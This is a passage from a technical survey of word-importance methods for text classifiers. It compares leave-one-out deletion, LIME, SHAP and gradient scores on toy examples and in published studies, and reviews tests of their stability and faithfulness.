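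They criticise an earlier study by Sinha and colleagues for exaggerating this kind of instability. That study used only 500 samples per explanation, so much of the change could have come from LIME's random sampling. By the square-root rule, random variation would be about three times as large with 500 samples as with 5,000. The study also allowed swaps of the top-ranked words, which alone would change the list.

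Burger and colleagues therefore did not change the top words, used between 1,500 and 4,500 samples depending on text length, and measured how much the ranking changed when they reran LIME on the unchanged text. For the BERT classifiers, the table shows the average share of the top words that stayed at the top.

| Texts | Same text, LIME rerun | Random synonym swaps | Swaps chosen to change the ranking |
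|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, top five words | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Symptoms, top three words | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Short posts, top two words | 87% | 75% | 71% |

For film reviews, the chosen swaps pushed 28% of the words out of the top five, but rerunning LIME without any swap pushed out 17%, so more than half of the apparent effect would have occurred anyway. The swaps still had a real effect, and they also roughly doubled the average change in rank, from 5.7 places to 11.4.

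It is less clear that LIME causes the rest. Burger and colleagues assume that texts with similar meanings should have similar explanations, but a classifier may process "gets" and "becomes" differently even when it gives both texts the same label, and a faithful method's scores would then have to change. They acknowledge that they haven't measured how much the classifier contributes. Computing LOO scores before and after each swap would help, because LOO involves no random sampling, so any change in its scores must come from the classifier's outputs.

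In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) looked for the smallest number of word swaps that would substantially change a ranking. Sometimes one was enough, as when changing "really sick" to "truly sick" in a patient's description of a fever reduced the similarity between the original and new rankings to 49%. Some other swaps changed what the patient reported, such as one that replaced "knees" with "hips".

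The results also depended heavily on the similarity measure. With the same search method and 50% similarity threshold, they succeeded on every symptom description using Kendall's rank distance but on only 30% using a weighted Jaccard index. They used just 20 short texts from each dataset and gave no figures for rerunning LIME on unchanged text, so their success rates may include some of the sampling noise that the earlier paper had tried to separate out.

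### Retraining the classifier

Scores for the same text can also change if the classifier changes. Knab and colleagues list the underlying model among the sources of unstable explanations. Neural networks usually start training from random values, so two copies trained on the same data can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" always appear together in the training reviews. One copy of the classifier might learn to rely on "superb" and the other on "wonderful". Both would give every such review the same label, but LOO would give all the credit to the word each copy relies on. Each ranking would be correct for its own copy, so more samples would not bring the rankings closer together. Similarly, an explanation of last month's spam filter may not apply to this month's retrained version.

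Differences of this kind arise by accident, but Stadler and colleagues note that people can also deliberately build models that mislead perturbation methods.

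## Why the methods rank the same words differently

Leave-one-out deletion (LOO) and LIME can give different scores even when both work as designed. The toy classifiers are the clearest evidence, because we know all their outputs, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

### The toy scores side by side

| Method | superb | wonderful | film | not | bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
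| LIME, all subsets weighted equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| LIME, default settings | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

LOO compares the full text only with texts missing one word, so it misses both redundant words of praise in Toy A. LIME also averages over texts with more words removed, including some with only one word of praise left.

In Toy B, LOO gives both words full credit for the combination "not bad", so its scores are higher than LIME's. But the order is the same, and "not" scores 0.3 higher than "bad" in every row.

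Hidden-state erasure can disagree with LOO and LIME because it scores the hidden state at a word's position, which can also contain information from other words. When the small attention network processes "superb film", LOO and LIME both give "film" a score of 0, but erasing the state at its position gives 1 because that state contains information from "superb".

### Removal, output and summary

*Explaining by Removing* describes three choices: how to remove words, which model output to measure, and how to summarize each word's influence. The usual versions of these methods often differ in more than one of these choices.

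| Method | What it removes | Output | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | One word | Usually the predicted label's probability | One difference per word |
| Word erasure, as Li and colleagues used it | One word | Log-likelihood of the correct label | Relative change in loss |
| Hidden-state erasure | The state at one position in one layer | Any output of the network | One difference per position |
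| LIME | Random sets of words, with all their occurrences | Probability of a chosen label | Coefficients of a weighted linear fit |

A difference between two published rankings could come from any of the columns. *Explaining by Removing* separates these possible causes in an experiment on census data, where a model built from decision trees uses 12 features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The paper combines six removal rules with five ways of summarising, which gives 30 methods, and compares their results for 256 people.

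The removal rule and the summary both affected the scores. Replacing features with default values, or with values drawn uniformly at random, gave very different scores from removal rules that kept closer to the real data. Among the summaries, the average output when a feature is present was the clear outlier, and it doesn't subtract the average when the feature is absent. In the one case the paper shows in detail, removing features individually also gave different scores from most other summaries. The suggested reason is saturation, meaning that the output barely changes while most features are still present, as in Toy A. The experiment used census records, which have no word order or grammar, so it doesn't show how large each effect is for text.

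### How LIME becomes leave-one-out deletion

LIME's scores approach leave-one-out scores as its bandwidth shrinks towards zero, provided that the text has no repeated words and LIME's sample includes the original text and every copy missing one word. This happens because copies missing two or more words lose weight faster than copies missing one. In a 20-word text at the default bandwidth of 0.25, a copy missing two words has 98% of the weight of a copy missing one. At a bandwidth of 0.01, it has about one twenty-thousandth of the weight.

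In the limit, the surrogate only has to match the original and the one-word deletions. These are $d+1$ outputs, and the surrogate has an intercept and $d$ coefficients, so it can match all of them exactly:

$$\beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k = f(x), \qquad \beta_0 + \sum_{k \neq i} \beta_k = f(x_{-i}).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\beta_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}) = s_i,$$

which is the LOO score. The result requires the same removal rule and output for both methods, and a surrogate that includes every word.

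It also leaves out the ridge penalty. If a user left the package's penalty at 1 and kept reducing the bandwidth, the one-word deletions would eventually have too little weight to outweigh the penalty, and all the coefficients would shrink to zero.

*Explaining by Removing* proves a version of this result in which the full text and the one-word deletions have equal weight and all other texts have none. Other weightings, also without a penalty, produce other well-known scores. The last two columns show what share of an interaction each word in it receives.

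| Texts that count in the fit | Resulting score | Share, two words | Share, three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text and one-word deletions | LOO score | 1 | 1 |
| All texts, equally | Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All texts, with Shapley weights | Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Empty text and single words | Effect of the word alone | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf and Shapley values come from game theory, where they measure how much each player contributes to a team. The Shapley value is also what Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method estimates. The fit produces it when a text that keeps $k$ of the $d$ words has the weight

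$$\pi(k) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}.$$

This weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, so the surrogate must match the classifier's output on both exactly. The scores therefore add up to the difference between those two outputs. For Toy B that difference is 0.3, and the Shapley values are 0.3 and 0. LOO's scores add up to 1.1 and default LIME's to 0.18.

If the words don't interact, all four rows give the same scores. All four also give 0 to a word that never changes the output. LIME's default weighting doesn't guarantee a score of 0 for such a word, which is how "film" can get 0.14.

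### Which of two words to keep

A ranking only depends on which of two words has the higher score, and there is a simple formula for this. Suppose that a text's weight depends only on how many words it keeps, as in LIME. Let $S$ be any set of words from the text that excludes words $i$ and $j$. With no penalty, the fitted coefficients satisfy

$$\beta_i - \beta_j = \text{weighted average over } S \text{ of } \big[f(S \text{ with } i) - f(S \text{ with } j)\big].$$

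The difference between the two words' coefficients depends only on the texts that contain exactly one of them. If a text contains both words, the surrogate's prediction depends on the sum of their coefficients, and if it contains neither, the prediction depends on neither coefficient. The remaining texts come in pairs of equal weight that are identical except that one contains $i$ and the other $j$. The surrogate predicts a difference of $\beta_i - \beta_j$ for every pair, so the best fit sets this to the weighted average of the classifier's actual differences. A ridge penalty shrinks this difference but can't reverse it. LIME's random sample only approximates the average, so sampling error can still swap words with similar scores.

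LOO and LIME both compare keeping word $i$ with keeping word $j$. LOO makes this comparison once, with all the other words present, while LIME averages it over many texts that are missing other words too.

This explains Toy B. With only two words, there are no others to remove, so every method in the family must compare "not" alone (0.4) with "bad" alone (0.1). The scores can differ in size and sign from method to method, but the gap between the two words' scores is always 0.3.

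The methods can rank words differently in longer texts. Suppose "superb" adds 0.2 to the probability of "positive" in a long review, and "laugh out loud" adds 0.3, but only if all three words are present. LOO scores "laugh" at 0.3 and ranks it above "superb". Most of LIME's samples are missing at least one of the three words, so "laugh" often contributes nothing. Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis implies that default LIME gives "laugh" about 0.13 and ranks "superb" first. With Shapley weights, "laugh" gets 0.1.

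For some classifiers, these methods must rank the words in the same order. A logistic regression on word presence gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights to get the log-odds. If one of two words is removed, the output is higher when the word with the larger weight is kept, whichever other words are present. LOO and an exact LIME fit therefore order the words identically from most positive to most negative, even if one uses probabilities and the other log-odds. A comparison on such a classifier can't show how often the methods would disagree on a network that combines words in more complicated ways.

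### Different neighbourhoods, different best fits

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) extends this view beyond deletion. It shows that eight methods, including LIME, occlusion (LOO with a substitute value) and gradient × input, approximate the model with a simpler function near one input. They differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem shows that no method can approximate the model best in every neighbourhood.

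Toy B is small enough to show the full trade-off between two linear models. One has the LOO scores as its coefficients, with a suitable intercept, and the other is the equal-weight LIME fit.

| Words left in the text | Classifier | Linear model from LOO | Equal-weight LIME fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (empty text) | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

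The LOO model is exact for the original text and its two nearest neighbours, but wrong by 0.8 on the empty text. The LIME fit is wrong by 0.2 on every text. Which is better depends on which texts the user cares about. For example, the LOO column is better for predicting the effect of one small edit.

A third option is to score groups of words instead of single words. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed where they fail. In Toy A, LOO and LIME both give the group "superb" and "wonderful" a score of 0.8 and "film" a score of 0. In Toy B, the group "not bad" scores 0.3. The methods now agree because the words that interact are in the same group. In a real review, though, someone first has to find out which words belong together.

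### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger negative result, but for a different class of methods. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of reference inputs, called the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

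SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The set of possible models must include models that follow any chosen pattern inside that neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition.

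Now suppose that a user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user may apply any test that relies only on the scores. The theorem then gives

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where each term is the test's worst-case chance of being right when one of the two descriptions is true. If a test is right at least 90% of the time for every model whose output rises, there must be models with a falling output for which it is right at most 10% of the time. Ignoring the scores and guessing at random would do no worse.

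The proof works because a complete score also depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the input. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, so two models can behave in opposite ways near the input and still get the same score.

This theorem is about how little we may learn from one method's scores. Sarpong and Commey describe it as making disagreement between methods mathematically unavoidable, but it would still hold if SHAP and integrated gradients agreed perfectly.

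It does not apply directly to LOO or LIME either, because neither is complete, as the sums for Toy B show. Words also differ from the features in the proof because a word is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to discrete features only if those features take more than a few values.

The experiments included LIME and used five tabular and three image datasets. They measured how well each method could predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random on images. This version of LIME added random noise to numbers instead of deleting words, so the results are only weak evidence about text.

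They advise defining the question precisely, then running the model enough times to answer it. For ten continuous features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs could detect over 90% of cases where the output is sensitive to small changes, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply. Some questions about text take far fewer runs. LOO needs only one extra run to test whether removing "superb" alone would change the output.

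*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) studies how much a user learns from an explanation when they already know the model's prediction. Common explanations are not informative if the user assumes little about the model, but they become informative once the user can assume that it is simple or robust. This fits the logistic regression example, where a user who knows that the word effects are additive can conclude much more from the same scores.

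### How much the methods agree in practice

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with LOO and with a gradient score, using networks that read text in both directions before applying attention. The gradient score is the size of the gradient × input shortcut, with the attention weights held fixed. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. If there are no ties, tau is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Where the table gives a range, its ends are the averages for the two classes.

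| Texts | Attention and gradients | Attention and LOO | Attention and gradients, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Long film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey and baseball messages | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business and world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hospital notes on diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

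LOO agreed with the gradient score more than with attention, by over 0.2 on average. LOO and the gradient score still disagreed considerably, even though the gradient score is meant to approximate LOO. Both scores were unsigned in this experiment, so their disagreement was not about whether a word supports or opposes a label.

The simpler network in the last column doesn't mix words before attention, so each attention weight applies to a single word. This is probably why agreement was much higher for that network. In the other networks, the vector at each position also contains information from neighbouring words, as the hidden state at "film" did. These networks are older than most current classifiers, but transformers mix words at least as thoroughly.

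Jain and Wallace use LOO and gradient scores because it is at least clear what they measure. They don't treat either as the correct answer, and they cite the problems that Feng and colleagues found with such scores.

Agreement is also low for methods other than attention. According to Sarpong and Commey, a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues compared six scoring methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem.

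#### Five medical abstracts

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME and occlusion on a transformer that assigns medical abstracts to five categories without any training on them. It takes the 20 highest-scoring tokens from each of five methods and measures their overlap with the Jaccard index (shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens).

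| Category of the abstract | LIME and occlusion | LIME and SHAP | Tokens chosen by all five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms (tumours) | 0.200 | 0.333 | metastatic |
| Digestive | 0.315 | 0.352 | liver |
| Nervous system | 0.380 | 0.200 | flap |
| Cardiovascular | 0.238 | 0.529 | parameters, metabolic |
| General | 0.036 | 0.136 | none |

The lowest index, 0.036, is what two lists would have if they shared one token out of 28 distinct tokens between them. Two random lists of 20 tokens from an abstract with 200 distinct tokens would share about two, giving an index of about 0.05. So for this text, LIME and occlusion agreed about as well as random lists would.

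Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that agreement is higher in categories where the classifier performs well. It classified only 6% of general abstracts correctly, against 75–86% in the other categories. But each row describes a single abstract, so the low agreement in the general category could be peculiar to that abstract.

Occlusion also replaced one token at a time with a mask, while LIME removes many whole words at once. LIME used 1,000 samples and one fixed seed, and the study doesn't report how much its list would change with another seed. Some of the disagreement is probably sampling error.

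#### A network trained to imitate LIME

*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) describes a small network trained to predict LIME's scores from a classifier's internal vectors, without running the classifier on shortened texts. On an emotion-recognition task, PLEX's top word matched LIME's nearly 80% of the time. The overlap was 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, then rose as the lists got longer.

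PLEX learned from LIME's scores, so the 80% overlap is not evidence that LIME is right. More surprisingly, PLEX shares only about half of LIME's top three words, even though it was trained to imitate LIME. Rahulamathavan and colleagues interpret the rise in overlap on longer lists as growing agreement on the broader set of important words, but longer lists also overlap more by chance. The texts averaged 22 words, so two random lists of ten would overlap by about 45%.

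### The top word and the long tail

Two methods may have a low rank correlation even when they agree on the words a reader cares about. Most words in a review have almost no effect on its label, and their order can depend on tiny differences in score. Suppose a 20-word review has two important words and 18 with scores near zero. If two methods agree completely about the important words but order the other 18 at random, Kendall's tau will average only about 0.19, because 153 of the 190 word pairs consist of two near-zero words.

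Tau can also be high when the methods disagree about the most important word. If they swap the top two words and agree on the rest, tau is 0.99.

Lists of 20 tokens have a similar problem when only a few tokens matter. If two methods agree on the five important tokens in a 200-token text and fill the other 15 places at random, their Jaccard index will be about 0.18. The methods could therefore agree on all the important tokens in the tumour abstract and still score 0.200, but 0.036 is too low for such agreement.

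On a task of detecting depression from text, PLEX and SHAP disagreed about sign mostly on words that barely mattered under either method. They gave the same sign to more than 75% of words overall, 91% of words with scores of at least 0.01 in absolute value, and 98% of those at 0.05 or above. PLEX is designed to imitate other methods' scores, so two independent methods might differ more on the larger scores.

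Redundancy can push important words into the tail of a LOO ranking, so ignoring the tail is not always safe. In Delaunay's hospital note, LOO ranked "glasses" above two of the stroke symptoms that LIME put in its top three. The differences between the LOO scores looked like noise, but the two methods still disagreed about the most important words. When all the LOO scores are tiny and the classifier is confident, a reader should suspect redundancy before concluding that no word matters.

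### Unreliable scores or different questions

Sarpong and Commey argue that each method defines importance differently, so asking which one is correct is usually the wrong question. Another interpretation of these results is that the methods are unreliable. On that view, they are all meant to measure a word's importance but give different answers, so most of them must be wrong, and a user cannot tell which.

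The toy scores support the second interpretation for most of the gap between LOO and LIME. LOO correctly gives "superb" a 0 because deleting this word alone doesn't change the classifier's output, and LIME correctly gives it 0.4 because the word matters on average across shortened texts. Calculating the scores more accurately wouldn't make them agree.

But different definitions don't explain every disagreement. "Film" has no effect on Toy A in any combination of words, so LIME's default score of 0.14 for it is an error under any sensible definition of importance. Differences between two runs of LIME on the same text are also errors, as are scores that reflect a classifier's reaction to broken grammar. Published comparisons mix these errors with real differences in definition, and a single correlation can't separate them.

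Agreement between methods is also limited evidence that they are right, because they can share the same errors. LIME and SHAP agreed most on average in the medical study, with a mean index of 0.31, but both work by removing many combinations of words. If a classifier handles damaged text badly, all methods that damage the text may wrongly highlight the same word.

A user with access to the classifier can find out what causes a particular disagreement. Rerunning LIME with different random seeds shows how much of it is sampling error. Using the same words, removal rule and output for both methods eliminates differences unrelated to how they summarise the results. The remaining disagreement should come mostly from interactions between words, which the user can test directly.

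If LIME ranks "superb" and "wonderful" highly but LOO scores both 0, the user can delete the two words together. In Toy A this lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so the words are redundant and neither score is wrong. If LOO gives a word a high score and LIME doesn't, the word's effect may depend on a nearby word, as the effect of "bad" depends on "not" in Toy B. The user can then test the word's effect with that neighbour deleted. Either check takes one or two extra model calls, and the user learns more about the classifier from it than from choosing between the two rankings.

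## Tests that remove the top-ranked words

Deleting a few chosen words shows whether a ranking makes sense for one text. To compare scoring methods over thousands of texts, researchers automate this check by removing the words each method ranks highest and measuring how far the classifier's output falls. If a ranking is good, the output should fall further than when they remove the same number of random words.

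### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two tests of this kind. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ top-ranked words of text $x$, and let $f$ be the probability of the label that the classifier originally predicted. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = f(x) - f(T_k \text{ alone}).$$

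A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because the classifier depends on the top words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly reproduce the output. Sufficiency is negative when the classifier gives its predicted class a higher probability with only the top words than with the whole text.

Both numbers depend on $k$, so researchers usually average over several values. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, instead remove one word at a time until all $n$ are gone:

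$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without } T_k)\big].$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". A deletion curve plots the output against the number of words removed. AOPC is the original output minus the curve's average height, which is the area under it. Both papers use the name AOPC, but their numbers aren't comparable because they average over different steps.

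For Toy A, which gives "superb wonderful film" a probability of 0.9, the calculation is short:

| Order of deletion | After one word | After two | After three | Area under the curve | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, wonderful, film | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| superb, film, wonderful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| film, superb, wonderful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

LIME ranks the two words of praise above "film", so it gets 0.53, the best possible result. Leave-one-out deletion (LOO) scores all three words 0. Breaking the ties at random puts "film" last a third of the time and gives LOO an average of 0.36, the same as a random ranking.

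### Grading deletion by deletion

LOO does badly on Toy A, but the test generally favours it. When $k = 1$, comprehensiveness is $f(x) - f(x_{-i})$, the LOO score of the top word. LOO puts the word with the largest such score first, so no other method can score higher than LOO at this step if the test uses the same removal rule and output. Even if the output falls only because deleting the word breaks the grammar, LOO still gets the top score, because the test makes the same deletion.

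The advantage is no longer guaranteed when a second word goes. In the notation used for interactions, removing words $i$ and $j$ together gives

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s_i + s_j - \sum_{W \text{ containing } i \text{ and } j} I(W).$$

LOO's scores include the first two terms but not the correction. In Toy A, the correction accounts for the entire 0.8 drop when "superb" and "wonderful" are both deleted. When interactions are small, LOO should keep most of its advantage throughout the curve.

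LIME also estimates the effects of removing words, so the tests favour it too, though less directly. Gradients and attention weights are computed without deleting words, so a good result for either is more independent evidence. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) raise a similar worry that tests that perturb one feature at a time may amount to validating one explanation with another. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, each ranking did best on the test that shared its removal rule.

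### LIME and occlusion against random rankings

DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, a simple gradient score, attention and random scores on seven datasets. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on six of them. The table shows the five datasets with a BERT-based classifier.

| Task | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Gradient | Random | Sufficiency: LIME | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
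| Film reviews | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.330 |
| Checking claims | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.136 | 0.122 |
| Questions about several sentences | 0.213 | 0.077 | 0.029 | −0.079 | 0.064 | 0.081 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.223 | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.226 | 0.224 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.487 |

On the commonsense questions, LIME agreed with human highlights slightly less than random scores did, but its comprehensiveness was three times that of random scores. The removal tests therefore measure something other than plausibility. The other two datasets consist of documents with thousands of tokens. Their classifiers were poor, with F1 scores below 0.5, and all the comprehensiveness scores were below 0.05.

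A study published soon afterwards came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, masked the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's F1 score. A smaller area means a better ranking. Their occlusion method is LOO with a zero vector in place of the word. These are the results for BERT:

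| Method | Sentence pairs | Long film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Gradient × input, norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |

On the long reviews, LIME and occlusion did worse than random scores. Both methods also did worse than random on the reviews and the tweets for a convolutional network, which detects short sequences of words. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are the most faithful. The plain gradient did about equally well with the mean and the norm, but gradient × input did much worse with the mean.

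Some of these comparisons are less reliable than they look. LIME's area under the curve on the long reviews varied by about 14 points between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds, which is more than the gap between LIME and the random baseline. The study also gives only one random baseline per dataset, although a random ranking should produce a different curve for each network. For instance, an LSTM had an F1 score of only 57% on the unmasked reviews, so its curve starts low and the area under it will be small for any ranking.

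Occlusion's score of 69.0 is harder to dismiss. It may reflect a mismatch, since the method inserted zero vectors while the test inserted mask tokens. Redundancy may also explain it. A review of more than 800 tokens probably contains many opinion words, so each would score near zero when removed alone. A few words whose removal happens to disturb the network could then outrank them all.

### Equal compute and a search for the best score

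Hase and colleagues object to running such tests on ordinary classifiers. They imagine a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training for this task. The classifier's output for that token depends largely on the random starting weights and other choices unrelated to sentiment, and so does every importance score calculated from that output.

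Their remedy is to train the classifier on shortened texts as well. Each training batch contains the original texts and a copy of each that keeps its label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. When many tokens were missing, the classifiers trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than the ordinary ones.

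They then compared explanation methods, allowing each about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. Some methods search directly for a set of words that scores well on the test. Random search draws sets of the allowed size, tries each on the classifier and keeps the best. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, starts from ten random sets and repeatedly moves to a neighbouring set if that improves the result. The table gives scores multiplied by 100 for the classifiers trained on shortened texts.

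| Task | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 27.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| Yes/no questions | −1.6 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 |
| Clinical trials | −14.9 | −12.7 | −20.3 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
| Checking claims | 0.4 | −1.2 | −3.7 | 22.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| Questions about several sentences | −5.9 | −6.0 | −9.8 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 |

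Only local search consistently beat random search. Across ten comparisons, including those on ordinary classifiers, LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine but better on comprehensiveness in seven.

Random search is a much harder baseline to beat than a random ranking, because it scores many sets of words on the test and keeps the best one. A 20-word text has only 190 pairs of words, so 1,000 draws would cover nearly all of them. If LIME loses to random search, it is an inefficient way to find words that score well, but its ranking may still be informative. The set chosen by random search is also unordered, so it doesn't show which of its words matters most.

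Training on shortened texts also lowered comprehensiveness scores, by up to 24 points for random search. Words whose removal collapses the output are easier to find when the classifier has never seen texts with missing words. An ordinary classifier's high score may therefore be partly due to its sensitivity to missing words.

### Removing words and retraining

Another way to keep damaged text from distorting the test is to train a new classifier on it. Hooker and colleagues introduced this procedure for images in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

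1. Train a classifier and score the words in every text of the dataset.
2. Replace the top 10% of the tokens in each text with a mask token.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on, and do the same with randomly chosen tokens.

If performance falls further than it does with random masking, the scores are faithful to some degree. If it doesn't, ROAR doesn't show whether the scores are wrong or the words are redundant. Madsen and colleagues give the example of the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier might rely only on "great", and a faithful method would rank that word first. But once "great" is masked, the new classifier can learn from "liked" and do just as well.

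Recursive ROAR addresses this problem by scoring the words again with the new classifier after each round of masking. "Liked" should now come first, and the next round removes it. In a test on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same useful information, Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing those four first, while ordinary ROAR gave a worse one. On hospital notes about diabetes, which are repetitive, only the recursive version showed that gradient scores did better than random ones.

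To reduce each curve to one number, they compare it with the curve for random masking:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and performance with everything masked}}.$$

A method that is no better than random gets 0%, and one that removes all the useful information at once gets 100%. The results depended heavily on the network and the task. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa but −13.9% with an LSTM. On the diabetes notes, it scored 11.4% with an LSTM, while attention scored 66.5%. These results give little basis for calling any one method the most faithful in general.

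Retraining creates a new problem, because the pattern of masks can reveal the label. Suppose a method marks "bad" as important in negative reviews but not in positive ones. Masking then leaves "bad" only in positive reviews, so the new classifier can learn that the word indicates a positive review. As a result, masking more words may improve performance. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

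The test also examines a series of new classifiers, so it can't show whether an explanation of one classifier is faithful. The comparison didn't include LIME or LOO. The amount of computation is a serious obstacle for LIME. The film-review training set has 17,212 texts, so scoring all of it once with 5,000 samples per text would take about 86 million model calls, and the recursive version would have to repeat this after every round.

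### Classifiers that accept masked text

Retraining is unnecessary if the original classifier can already handle any pattern of masks. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) achieve this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* with a small change to the last stage of training. They leave half of each batch unchanged. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens.

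RoBERTa classifiers trained this way lost no accuracy on normal text across 16 datasets. When every token was masked, they did about as well as always guessing the most common label, while ordinary classifiers did worse. In a statistical test of the networks' internal vectors, masked texts consistently resembled the training data only for the classifiers trained this way.

The faithfulness test masks the top-ranked tokens, rescores the rest and repeats. The table gives the area between the random curve and each method's curve, in percent. Unlike an absolute score, a signed score distinguishes words that support the label from words that count against it.

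| Method | Film-review sentences | Artificial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| LOO, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| LOO, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Gradient, norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Beam search searches directly for the masking order that scores best on the test, keeping several promising orders at each step. LOO came close to it on both datasets, and Madsen and colleagues report that these two methods were generally the most faithful. Atanasova and colleagues had found the reverse, with occlusion often no better than random and the gradient norms ranked first.

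Several differences could explain the reversal. The classifiers had been trained on masked text, LOO used the same mask token as the test, and the procedure recalculated the scores after each round. But the shared mask token and the recalculation also make the test more circular. When LOO recalculates its scores, it removes the tokens that now lower the output most, which is a simple search for a good test score. Training with masks makes the deletions less disruptive, but the test still isn't independent of LOO.

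Signed scores have a further advantage. Removing the words they rank highest deletes support for the correct label and leaves the words that oppose it, which can push the classifier towards the wrong answer. On the film-review sentences, accuracy fell below its level with everything masked, and LOO's RACU was 171%, well above the supposed maximum.

Madsen and colleagues expect masked training to make LOO itself more faithful, but they have no direct comparison with ordinary classifiers because they consider the test invalid for those models. The nine scores they compared did not include LIME. The approach also requires control over training, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

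### Scores from different classifiers

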